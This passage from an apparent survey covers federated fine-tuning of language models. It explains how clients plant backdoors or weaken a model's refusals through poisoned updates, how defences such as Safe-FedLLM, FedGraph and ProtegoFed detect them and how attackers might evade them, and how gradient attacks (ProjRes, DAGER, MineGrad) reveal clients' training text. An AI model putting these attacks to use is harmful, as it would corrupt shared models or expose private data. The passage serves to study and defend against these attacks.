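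A server can reduce the differences between updates before it applies a robust rule. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing these defences, includes several methods for doing this. Nearest neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its n − f closest updates, including itself. In the example with five clients, each honest update becomes 1.0875 and the attacker's becomes 3.35, so the median equals the average of the original honest updates.

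Bucketing shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust aggregation rule to the group averages. However, one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. If ten clients form five pairs, two attackers can corrupt two of the five averages, which is more than Krum tolerates. Neither mixing nor bucketing can avoid the general limit on aggregation rules, because the limit also applies to the rule formed by combining either method with a robust rule.

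### What changes with language models

An update's distance from the mean becomes a weaker check when updates have millions of parameters. In the Llama-2-7B example with 16,777,216 trainable parameters, honest updates with a standard deviation of σ in each parameter lie about 4,096σ from their mean. An attacker could match the mean in almost every parameter, shift 10,000 chosen parameters by about 41σ each, and be no farther from the mean than an honest client's update.

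Rules that check each parameter separately would catch such a shift, but small errors across many parameters can add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without strong assumptions about the gradients, the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean exceeds the lowest achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. That factor is about 4,096 here.

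Bulyan combines the two approaches. It selects a group of updates with Krum, then averages the values closest to the median for each parameter. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, or 11 clients for two attackers. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) instead applies robust rules to each layer separately and compares directions using cosine distance. This prevents large differences in one layer from hiding a change in another, but a rule such as Krum may select different clients for different layers and produce a combination of layers that no client trained.

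The overall length of the noise also grows with the number of parameters. In this example, a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter would give a length of about 4.1, more than the clipping limit of 3 that worked for Sun and colleagues. Their settings therefore cannot simply carry over to a language model.

FoolsGold has to store a running total of each client's updates, and each total is as large as a single update. That is manageable for ten institutions, but 8.5 million phones would require about 285 terabytes even with LoRA. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of clients. FoolsGold limits the work by concentrating on the parameters that matter most in the model's output layer, but LoRA fine-tuning often leaves that layer frozen. Centred clipping, which also uses past updates, needs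 to store only the previous round's combined update and limits how far each client's update can depart from that one.

With LoRA, the server must also decide whether to apply a rule to B and A separately or to their product. In the earlier example with single numbers, two honest clients send (b, a) = (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and an attacker sends (1, 1). The medians of b and a are both 1, so the shared product is 1, as the attacker wanted. Averaging the factors gives only 0.49. The median of the three products is 0.1, the honest value.

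Applying the median to products takes a lot of computation at the matrix sizes used in practice, because the server must build every product in full and then compress the result. Krum avoids both steps, because the server can use small matrices to calculate the distances between products, as Jeon and colleagues do, and then adopt the chosen client's own B and A. RFA's geometric median is a weighted average of the clients' updates, so the server could find the weights from the same distances, but it would still have to compress the averaged product. The hypergraph defence from Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), a robust rule designed for LoRA, also examines products but averages the factors separately.

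Even a rule that measures the right quantity can fail if poisoned data produce ordinary-looking updates, as in the attacks by Ye and colleagues and by Al Mamun and colleagues on a model's refusals. FLTrust might do better, depending on the server's data, because it compares clients' updates with one computed from that data instead of with one another. If the server had only ordinary questions with helpful answers, a client that taught the model to answer harmful requests could still get a high score. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals might lower that score. Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust only on image classifiers, so their results do not show whether this would work.

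## Detecting malicious clients and poisoned data in language-model training

Krum, the median and similar rules apply the same test to updates from any kind of model. In 2026, several groups published defences designed for the LoRA updates of language models. Safe-FedLLM trains a classifier to recognise harmful updates, FedGraph measures how closely clients resemble one another, and ProtegoFed has honest clients search their own data for poisoned examples. Each did well in its developers' tests, but the developers describe malicious updates in conflicting ways.

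### A classifier trained on known attacks

Tao and colleagues designed Safe-FedLLM against the attack from Ye and colleagues, in which malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. For each client, Safe-FedLLM takes the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer since local training began. It puts these numbers into one long list x, rescales the list to length 1, and calculates the probability that the update is malicious:

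s = σ(aᵀx + c)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because of the rescaling, s depends only on the update's direction. The defender gets the values of a and c in advance from a ten-round simulation in which half the clients are malicious, labelling every update as benign or malicious. The classifier doesn't change after that.

The defender needs examples of the attack before training starts. The defender's simulation must also use the same base model and the same random starting values for LoRA as the real clients. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that matching the starting values may be difficult and a classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another.

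The simulated and real clients used different examples from the same datasets, so the results show that the classifier recognises new cases of attacks it was trained on. Tao and colleagues report no test on unfamiliar attacks, such as a backdoor or poisoned data that teach a model to refuse ordinary questions. The classifier may also have learned to distinguish the datasets by topic or style. Testing it on an honest client that trained on dangerous questions paired with refusals would have been a useful check.

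Safe-FedLLM has three variants, which turn the classifier's output into a weight for each client:

- Step-Level classifies the update after each of the client's ten local training steps and counts a step as malicious if s is at least 0.8. The weight is the share of benign steps, with older rounds counting for less.
- Client-Level classifies only the final update, converts s into a weight, and averages it over all the rounds in which the client has taken part.
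- Shadow-Level has each client train a second set of LoRA matrices that never enters the shared model. This keeps the classifier's input stable while the shared model changes. If a share ρ of the steps look malicious, the weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, so one suspicious step in ten reduces it to 0.48 and five reduce it to 0.008.

The server multiplies these weights by the usual FedAvg weights before averaging the updates. If the average weight in a round is below 0.2, the server leaves the model unchanged.

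The server picked three of ten clients in each of 100 rounds, as in Ye and colleagues' tests. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the malicious data, the MD-Judge safety score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 75.77 without an attack to 20.77 with two malicious clients and 14.81 with three. The table gives MD-Judge scores with three malicious clients, all using BeaverTails.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
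|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| Plain averaging | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Best of seven existing defences | 20.58 | 7.69 | 67.12 | 64.62 |
| Step-Level | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Client-Level | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
| Shadow-Level | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

Shadow-Level came within three points of the unattacked model in all four cases. The other two variants were less consistent, and on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat both did worse than DnC, which needs no labelled attacks.

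On Llama, Shadow-Level caught more than 99 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of honest ones. Client-Level caught every malicious update but wrongly flagged between 2.5 and 17 per cent of honest ones. The defence doesn't need an honest majority because it classifies each update separately. When five of the ten clients were malicious, Shadow-Level still scored 75.38 on Llama with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

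The defence added five minutes to a training run of 2 hours and 35 minutes. Shadow-Level also doubled the memory requirement, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, because it trained both sets of matrices in parallel.

However, Shadow-Level relies on malicious clients to cooperate. Each client trains the second set of matrices itself, and the method does not check that the client uses the same data for both sets. A malicious client could train the second set on harmless data and receive full weight. Step-Level has a similar weakness, since only the client knows what happened at each local step.

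Client-Level needs only the final update, which the server already receives. But the classifier becomes less precise as the shared model changes, so Client-Level and Step-Level stop adjusting the clients' weights after round 20. A client that behaved honestly until then could attack in the remaining 80 rounds without having its weight reduced.

### Clients that resemble one another

Clients that plant the same backdoor share a goal, so their updates may resemble one another more than honest updates do. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, built a defence on this idea that needs no labelled attacks. The server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of LoRA updates and links two clients if the value is above 0.8. It then describes each client's position in the resulting graph with three numbers:

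- Degree is the number of clients it has links to.
- Betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients.
- Closeness measures how near it is to all the other clients.

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN searches for a group of more than half the clients whose numbers are similar. The server discards updates from clients outside this group and combines the rest.

Chen and colleagues give two examples, each with four malicious and six honest clients. Each malicious client had three links in both examples, while the honest clients had none in the first and five each in the second. Every client had a betweenness of zero. FedGraph can pick out the honest clients in both examples because all six have nearly the same values and they form a majority. In the second example, the honest clients were at least as closely connected as the attackers, so unusual similarity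 alone could not have identified the attackers, who stood out because they formed a separate, smaller group.

The main experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The malicious clients poisoned half of their examples and enlarged their updates by a fifth. The experiments covered five ways of inserting a trigger and four attack goals: making the model answer harmful requests, reply with insults, refuse ordinary requests, or mislabel the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over the five triggers.

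| Attacker's goal | Plain averaging, without trigger | Plain averaging, with trigger | FedGraph, without trigger | FedGraph, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 44.0% | 47.2% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| Insult the user | 1.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refuse | 0.4% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Mislabel sentiment | 45.3% | 71.6% | 40.2% | 40.7% |

In the sentiment test, FedGraph removed most of the trigger's effect. The success rate stayed near 40 per cent, although the abstract says it fell consistently below 10 per cent, but it was about the same without the trigger. With only two labels to choose from, a model can often give the attacker's label without having a backdoor. One trigger still raised the rate from 34 to 46 per cent. For the other three goals, across all three models tested, the success rate with the trigger was above 10 per cent in 5 of 45 cases and reached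 21 per cent in the worst.

The first row, with plain averaging, shows almost no difference between requests with and without the trigger. The poisoned data had weakened the model's refusals in general, so the attack was hardly a backdoor.

When the attack aimed to make the model insult the user, FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly discarded 2.3 per cent of honest ones. FLAME and FreqFed also use HDBSCAN, but apply it to the updates instead of to positions in a graph. FLAME caught about 19 per cent of malicious clients and FreqFed about 23 per cent, and both discarded about half of the honest ones. This suggests that they often treated the attackers' tight group as the normal one.

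FedGraph is much worse at finding a lone attacker, which it caught only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. If the honest clients have no links, a lone attacker looks the same because it has none either. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attacker's average success rate was only about 10 per cent under plain averaging. But when three attackers used a trigger based on the current year, FedGraph caught them only 17 per cent of the time. Their success rate was 34 per cent with FedGraph, compared with 31 per cent under plain averaging.

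The honest clients' data differed mainly in length, because Chen and colleagues sorted the examples into five length categories and divided each category unevenly among the clients. Institutions with different topics and writing styles would probably send more varied updates, and some might form small groups that FedGraph would discard.

The results also provide little evidence that FedGraph preserves a model's usefulness. Perplexity was 353 with FedGraph, about 256,000 with plain averaging and about 459,000 with FreqFed. A Llama-2 model that treated all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would have a perplexity of 32,000, so either plain averaging and FreqFed left models that predicted text worse than random guessing, or the measurement was wrong. BLEU was only about 0.01 out of 1 for every method, including FedGraph.

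The hypergraph defence that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 also examines relations between clients, but a neural network learns how to use them. The server groups each client with the clients whose updates are most similar to its own. The network summarises each client's update and history in a short list of numbers, then tries to reconstruct the groups from these summaries. The defence reduces a client's weight if the network reconstructs its links poorly or if its summary has changed a lot since the previous round.

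On news classification with the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the defence achieved an average accuracy of 88.95 per cent, compared with 85.68 per cent for Multi-Krum, 87.47 per cent for FLTrust and 88.00 per cent for FoolsGold. Li and colleagues give no results for plain averaging or for training without an attack, so it is unclear how much damage the attackers did or how much of it the defence prevented.

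### Poisoned examples on honest clients

Discarding a client's whole update wastes its good data, and it is no solution when every client has some poisoned examples. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore have the clients remove poisoned examples before training starts. The clients are honest but have collected text that an attacker contaminated. The method has four steps:

1. Each client calculates a separate gradient for every training example, using only a B matrix in the model's last layer. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a mixture of slowly and rapidly varying patterns.
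2. The client sorts its examples into clusters and sends the server the average of the largest cluster, called its centroid.
3. The server sorts the clients' centroids into clusters, averages the largest cluster, and sends the result to every client.
4. Each client adds this global centroid to its own examples, sorts them again, and keeps only those in the same cluster as the global centroid.

If the clusters are not clearly separate, the client treats all of its data as clean.

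The poisoned examples form a cluster because they pair many different questions with the same backdoor output, whereas clean examples have many different answers. But one client may have too few examples for the cluster to be obvious. When each of ten clients ran GraCeFul, an earlier method for data held in one place, on its own data, it found only 47 to 79 per cent of poisoned examples. The global centroid gives each client a reference point based on all clients' data.

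In the main tests of ProtegoFed, 25 clients trained a model to answer factual questions, and a tenth of each client's examples were poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 21 to nearly 100 per cent across 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. ProtegoFed reduced it to zero in all 16 and found between 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples. Where it found 92 per cent, about a quarter of the examples it discarded were clean. When all the data were clean, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The defence took about 13 seconds, or 1 per cent of the training time.

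The server's step relies on clean centroids forming the largest cluster. Zhao and colleagues tested a federation in which 60 per cent of clients had mostly poisoned data. The clients found 11 per cent of poisoned examples without the global centroid and 99 per cent with it. However, the heavily poisoned clients were split evenly between two backdoors, so each group was smaller than the clean one. If they had all had the same backdoor, the largest cluster would probably have been poisoned, and the server would have sent every client the wrong reference point.

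ProtegoFed also needs a second defence against malicious clients, which can keep their poisoned data. When 40 per cent of clients did this and sent false centroids, the honest clients still found 99.5 per cent of their own poisoned examples, but the backdoor's success rate was 40 per cent. Adding FreqFed to filter the clients' updates reduced the success rate to zero. FreqFed alone had left it at about 98 per cent, so each defence stopped a part of the attack that the other did not.

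In every main test, the backdoor's output was the same short phrase containing a link. The harmful answers in Ye and colleagues' attack differ between requests, so their gradients may not cluster as clearly.

### Why the findings on malicious updates conflict

Ye and colleagues compared the directions of clients' updates and saw no cluster of malicious clients. Tao and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate malicious updates from honest ones, and Chen and colleagues found malicious updates that were very similar to each other. These findings can all be correct because the three groups used different methods on different attacks.

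Labelled examples probably explain much of the difference between Ye and colleagues' result and Tao and colleagues'. Suppose that honest updates have length 1 and point in random directions, and that harmful training adds a component of length 0.1 in one fixed direction. The cosine similarity of two malicious updates rises by only about 0.01, too little to show in a chart of similarities. But if each update contains 40,000 numbers, an honest update's component in that direction is typically only 0.005. A classifier that has learned the direction from labelled examples would therefore measure a difference 20 times the normal variation. Real updates vary more in some directions than in others, so the advantage is usually smaller.

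Tao and colleagues' results support this explanation. On Llama, seven defences that used no labels did little against the attack that Safe-FedLLM stopped. But their figure showing separate groups is weak evidence, because they used the labels to choose a view that separates the groups. A linear classifier can also separate almost any two sets of examples if each example contains more numbers than there are examples. The detection rates on updates from the real training run are much stronger evidence.

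The timing of the measurements also matters. Ye and colleagues compared updates only in the last round, but a backdoor's signal can fade once the model has learned the backdoor. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on the first ten rounds of a simulation and found that it became less precise in later rounds, except when it used the separate matrices in Shadow-Level.

The effect of layer choice is less clear. Tao and colleagues use the first layer in Safe-FedLLM but do not compare it with others. Zhao and colleagues tested three layers of a 32-layer model for ProtegoFed, and the first performed worst.

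| Matrix examined | Poisoned examples found | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B, last layer | 100% | 0% |
| B, middle layer | 82% | 0% |
| B, first layer | 28% | 58% |
| A, last layer | 37% | 32% |

The comparison with ProtegoFed suggests that the first layer has no general advantage, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain Safe-FedLLM's success by itself. The first layer may still suit Safe-FedLLM, because the two methods have different tasks. ProtegoFed sorts single examples of a backdoor without labels, while Safe-FedLLM classifies updates from clients that trained on harmful answers.

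The result for A is probably poor because A's gradients are zero when ProtegoFed runs, so they contain no information about the examples. ProtegoFed runs before training starts, when B is still at LoRA's initial value of zero, and the gradient for A is Bᵀ multiplied by other terms. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the difference to the starting values, but they say that A's random values distort the clusters.

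The type of attack probably explains why Chen and colleagues found such similar malicious updates. Their attackers used the same trigger and usually taught the model a single response, which would push every malicious update in a similar direction. Ye and colleagues' attackers, by contrast, trained on varied answers from two sources.

The honest clients' data also differed between the studies. When the attackers in Chen and colleagues' experiments tried to make the model answer harmful requests, the honest clients trained on refusals of similar requests, so the two groups pulled the model in opposite directions. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the honest clients trained mostly on ordinary conversations, in which a direct answer was usually correct. The same malicious client could therefore be easy to detect in one federation and nearly impossible to detect in another.

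None of the three groups ran all of these methods on the same saved updates. Doing so for each layer and at several points in training would show how much each factor matters.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can try to avoid whatever it measures. Tao and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who control fewer clients or poison fewer examples to look less alike become too weak to matter, and that a few attackers cannot compensate by sending much larger updates. When they doubled the size of malicious updates, the model produced meaningless repetition. But they did not test attackers who keep the same number of clients and make their updates differ from one another. If the honest clients had no links in the graph, attackers without links would look just like them.

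Zhao and colleagues tested an attack meant to evade ProtegoFed. The attacker paired one trigger with four different outputs so that the poisoned examples would look less alike. ProtegoFed found only 62 per cent of them, but the backdoor worked just 0.75 per cent of the time even without a defence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade detection and still plant an effective backdoor, but one unsuccessful attack is weak evidence for that.

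Research on watermarking suggests that a client can sometimes make a recognisable update look normal while preserving its effect on the model. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies honest clients that hide a statistical mark in their training text so that they can later show that a model learned from it. The server is the adversary and uses robust aggregation to remove the mark. One robust aggregation rule, RandEigen, filtered out the marked updates so effectively that existing watermarks could no longer be detected reliably. Huang and colleagues then adjusted the marked updates to resemble ordinary ones. In a test with 30 clients, the mark survived RandEigen even when a client's marked text made up only 3.3 per cent of the training data.

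## Inferring membership and recovering text from shared updates

An honest-but-curious server or client can try to learn about other clients' data in two ways. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text, such as one patient's record, and tests whether a client trained on it. In text reconstruction, the attacker recovers text it has never seen. The strongest recent attacks of both kinds use the same algebra.

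### Why a gradient contains traces of its inputs

A linear layer multiplies each input vector x by a weight matrix W. A language model has one such vector for every token in the batch. During training, the client calculates an error signal δ for each token, which measures how the prediction error responds to the layer's output. The gradient for W adds up one matrix per token:

G = Σᵢ δᵢ xᵢᵀ

Each row of G is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the rows lie in the inputs' span, the set of all vectors that scaling and adding the inputs can produce. The server receives only G but can calculate this span from it.

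Suppose a batch holds the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with error signals (2, 1) and (1, 3). The gradient's rows are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), which span every vector whose third number is 0. To test a candidate, the server finds the closest vector in the span and measures its distance from the candidate, called the residual. Both inputs in the batch have a residual of 0. The candidate (0, 0, 1) has a residual of 1, so the server can rule it out. But (1, 1, 0) also has a residual of 0, although it was not in the batch.

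Such false matches are rare when the vectors are long and the batch is small. If the inputs have 4,096 numbers and the batch has 100 tokens, the residual of a random vector is about 99 per cent of the vector's length. With 4,000 tokens, it is only 15 per cent. With 4,096 or more, the inputs can span the whole space, in which case every candidate passes.

The layer's output width sets another limit, because a gradient with m rows spans at most m dimensions. If the layer in the example had only one output, the gradient might be the single row (2, 1, 0). The true input (1, 0, 0) would then leave a residual of 0.45 and fail the test. An exact test therefore needs fewer tokens than each input vector has entries, and no more tokens than the layer has outputs.

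Local training quickly exceeds these limits. At 20 tokens per example, the client described earlier, with 5,000 examples, would process 100,000 tokens per pass. In layers after the first, the inputs also change as the client updates its weights, so the vectors that the server calculates from the original model no longer match them exactly. The algebra assumes plain gradient steps, but optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter separately, so the rows of the resulting update need not lie in the span of the inputs.

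### Older membership tests

Membership tests usually give each text a score and classify the text as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test finds, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. A common summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

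A membership test with a high AUC can still flag mostly non-members when members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 records, of which 100 are members. A test with a true positive rate of 80 per cent finds 80 of them. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it also flags 990 non-members, so fewer than one in 13 of the flagged records is a member. If the false positive rate is 1 per cent instead, it flags 99 non-members, and nearly half of the flagged records are members.

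Deng and colleagues sort earlier tests for federated learning into four groups:

- Loss tests assume that the model predicts its training texts better than other texts.
- Gradient tests calculate the gradient that a text would produce and compare it with the client's update.
- Training-dynamics tests follow a text over many rounds and look for unusually fast improvement.
- Tests based on other clients use their updates to estimate what a non-member looks like, then check whether the target client's update differs.

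Membership tests based on loss and those based on gradients both have trouble with fine-tuned language models. A low loss may only mean that a text is easy to predict. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) notes that a good language model can also predict unseen text well, which produces false positives. Gradient tests work best when the gradients of different examples are nearly at right angles, but Deng and colleagues found that they remain highly correlated in a fine-tuned language model.

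Fine-tuning also gives an attacker little time to observe a trend. In tests, the language model BERT-Base nearly converged after one pass through a set of film reviews, whereas an image classifier needed more than twenty passes through its data. Comparing clients fails when members and non-members produce similar gradients. Some older tests also require the attacker to train imitation models, which takes a lot of computation for large language models.

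### ProjRes

Deng and colleagues' own attack, ProjRes, avoids these problems by testing the span directly. The server needs only one client's gradient from one round, and it trains no model of its own. The attack has six steps:

1. The server runs the candidate text through the shared model and records the vector that enters a layer the client trains.
2. It takes the client's gradient for that layer and calculates the span.
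3. It projects the candidate's vector onto the span, which gives the closest vector there.
4. It subtracts this projection from the original vector.
5. It adds up the absolute values of the differences to get the residual.
6. It calls the text a member if the residual is below a threshold.

The server adds up the absolute values of the differences because the differences are small but spread over many numbers. For one 768-number vector, the absolute values averaged about 0.13 and added up to about 100.

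The main experiments used 30 clients, each with a batch of 16 texts, and usually ran the attack in round 50. The clients trained adapters, small two-layer modules inserted into a frozen model. The first layer of each adapter had half as many outputs as inputs. Each trial tested one member and one non-member, and each experiment had 100 trials. The table gives the AUC of ProjRes, with the best AUC among seven older tests in brackets.

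| Model | CoLA | SST | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.00 (0.75) | 1.00 (0.71) | 0.89 (0.61) | 0.81 (0.74) |
| GPT2-Large | 1.00 (0.70) | 1.00 (0.72) | 0.88 (0.56) | 0.82 (0.66) |
| Llama3-8B | 1.00 (0.57) | 1.00 (0.58) | 0.94 (0.55) | 0.73 (0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 (0.59) | 1.00 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.54) | 0.87 (0.66) |

The abstract describes the accuracy as near 100 per cent, but this is true only for CoLA and SST, two collections of short sentences. IMDB's film reviews average about 234 words, so 16 of them contain more than 3,700 words, while the first adapter layer for Llama3-8B has only 2,048 outputs. Yelp's tips are short but vary widely in length, and Deng and colleagues blame the lower accuracy there on the filler tokens that pad each text to the length of the longest one in its batch.

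The threshold results are more encouraging for an attacker than the Yelp AUC. On BERT-Base, a threshold of 0.01 gave 92 per cent accuracy with no false positives, so ProjRes found 84 per cent of members. But the test used only 100 non-members, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

ProjRes also worked with large batches. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B in five ways on SST, and the AUC was 1.00 for all five with batches of up to 64. With 1,024 sentences, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. This is better than expected from the limit on tokens, since 1,024 sentences contain nearly 20,000 words and the model's vectors have 5,120 numbers. Repeated words and similar contexts may have reduced the number of independent directions. However, the reported scores for batches of 384 and 640 are identical in all five configurations, as are those for 512 and 786. Some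 of these scores are probably copying errors.

One of the five configurations used LoRA, but with 2,560 neurons, equivalent to that same rank, whereas federated experiments often use ranks between 4 and 32. At rank 16, the A matrix has 16 outputs, so an exact span test could handle only 16 tokens, fewer than many sentences contain. Members might still leave slightly smaller residuals than non-members, but these results do not show how well ProjRes would detect that difference.

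The attack uses one client's single-step gradient, so the total number of clients makes no difference. On CoLA, the AUC stayed at 1.00 with 5 to 200 clients.

### From guessing text to recovering it exactly

The first reconstruction attacks used gradient matching. The attacker starts with random input, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until that gradient resembles the client's. This works fairly well for images, because the attacker can adjust each pixel slightly. Text is harder to recover because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps.

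LAMP (2022) alternates between adjusting the input and rearranging the tokens, using a language model to favour word orders that sound natural. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) states that LAMP works only with small batches and short texts.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of this guesswork with a span test. A model's vocabulary is finite, so the server can test every token. It first checks which tokens' vectors lie in the span of the gradient from the first attention layer. This shows which tokens the client used, but usually not their order.

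The server builds sentences by extending each possible beginning one token at a time. It runs each extension through the first block of the model and checks the result against the gradient of the second attention layer. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right, so the vector for a beginning does not depend on later words, and the server can discard a wrong beginning at once. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first check reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second identified exactly the 32 correct ones.

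Researchers usually score the recovered text against the original with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words and ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, both from 0 to 100. If the original is "The nurse called the doctor" and the recovered text is "The doctor called the nurse", ROUGE-1 is 100 and ROUGE-2 is 75.

With GPT-2 on CoLA, LAMP scored 73 on ROUGE-1 and 43 on ROUGE-2 with one sentence per batch. With eight sentences, it scored 9 and 2. DAGER scored 100 on both measures at both batch sizes. The next table shows DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores for larger batches. Rotten Tomatoes is a collection of film reviews with longer sentences than CoLA's.

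| Model (numbers per vector) | Dataset | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 (768) | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B (4,096) | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B (4,096) | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The attack's scores on GPT-2 collapse when the number of tokens approaches or exceeds 768, the length of the model's vectors. Llama-2's vectors are more than five times as long, so even a batch of 128 sentences stays within the limit. A larger model can therefore leak more text from the same batch. The attack took over two hours per batch of 128 on Llama-2, but that would be unlikely to deter an attacker who wanted a particular client's data.

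DAGER is much less effective on encoder models such as BERT. In these models, every word's vector depends on the whole sentence, so the server cannot build up a sentence word by word and has to test complete combinations. With eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences, ROUGE-1 fell to 37 and ROUGE-2 to 11.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning to gradual adjustment but keeping the span as the target. Its attack moves all the input vectors towards the spans revealed by the first 15 layers. It also requires the recovered vectors to cover those spans, because otherwise it could pass the test by repeating one correct word. On the encoder model EmbeddingGemma-300M, it scored about 60 on ROUGE-1 for batches of up to 16 texts. It can try 500 random starting points with up to 3,000 adjustments each, and it assumes the server knows the number of texts in the batch and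 the length of each.

### What local steps and low ranks prevent

Petrov and colleagues also tested DAGER on FedAvg updates. The vectors entering the first attention layer depend only on the frozen token embeddings, so they stay the same however many steps the client takes. The second layer's inputs change a little, but the server can treat them as fixed if the steps are small enough.

In one test, a client trained GPT-2 on 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, making ten passes in batches of four, or 40 steps. DAGER recovered the text with a ROUGE-1 score of 95. The score was 96 with twice as many passes, but fell to 84 when each step was five times as large.

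Taking many steps therefore gives little protection by itself. The amount of different text the client uses matters more, and 16 sentences is far less than most clients would have. If Sandia used a hundredth of its 150 million tokens in one round, the token count would be more than 300 times the 4,096 numbers in a Llama3-8B vector. DAGER's FedAvg results apply best to a client with very little data, such as a phone or a small clinic.

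LoRA limits the attack further. The A matrix is applied directly to the layer's input, so its gradient has the form the attack needs, but that gradient has only as many rows as the LoRA rank. Because A's gradient is zero at the start of training, Petrov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three passes before attacking it. At rank 256, with batches of four sentences, DAGER scored about 95. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that it would fail at the ranks most people use, which they put at 1 to 64.

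At rank 16, a gradient carries no information about 4,080 of the 4,096 directions in which a word's vector could vary, so many different texts fit it equally well. Meerza and colleagues tried to get around this limit with FedSpy-LLM, an attack that combines gradient matching with a penalty on any part of a recovered vector that lies outside the gradient's span. The attack then arranges the words by comparing the gradients of partial sentences with the client's gradient.

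The reported results for parameter-efficient methods are strong. But the penalty is justified only if the true vectors lie in the span, and they generally do not when a batch contains more tokens than the rank. With ordinary LoRA settings, the penalty could pull the reconstruction away from the correct text, and the gradient matching would have to compensate.

A malicious server can get around the limit more easily because it chooses the model that clients train. Sami and colleagues' attack, MineGrad, alters the frozen model and the LoRA matrices so that each column of B's gradient mostly contains one token's vector. With a rank of r, each layer then exposes up to r tokens, and the server makes different layers expose different parts of the text. With 11 usable layers and a rank of 8, it could recover up to 88 tokens.

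The altered model may train badly, but Sami and colleagues argue that phone users would not notice, because training runs in the background. Institutions are better placed to catch the attack. MineGrad uses position values of around 100, while ordinary word vectors mostly stay between −1 and 1. A client that compared the model with the publisher's original would find the change immediately. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes another data reconstruction attack, NeuroImprint, which uses a "privacy backdoor" against federated fine-tuning with FedAvg.

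### Recovering text from the combined model

The attacks above mostly assume that the attacker sees each client's update, but an ordinary client sees only the combined result. It can subtract its own contribution, but with three or more clients, the remainder still mixes the text of all the others. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) also attacks an aggregated gradient, but with the server as the attacker.

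Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, built an attack for such a client. It works in five steps:

1. The client calculates the average gradient from the change in the shared model and removes its own part.
2. It looks at the gradient of the embedding layer, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only tokens that occurred as inputs have non-zero rows.
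3. It assembles these tokens into candidate sentences. The output layer's gradient indicates which beginnings came before each token, and the model itself indicates which sentences sound natural.
4. For each candidate, it calculates the gradient that the sentence would have produced. It accepts the sentence if the average contains matching contributions from several of its words, all at about the same scale.
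5. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and starts again with what is left.

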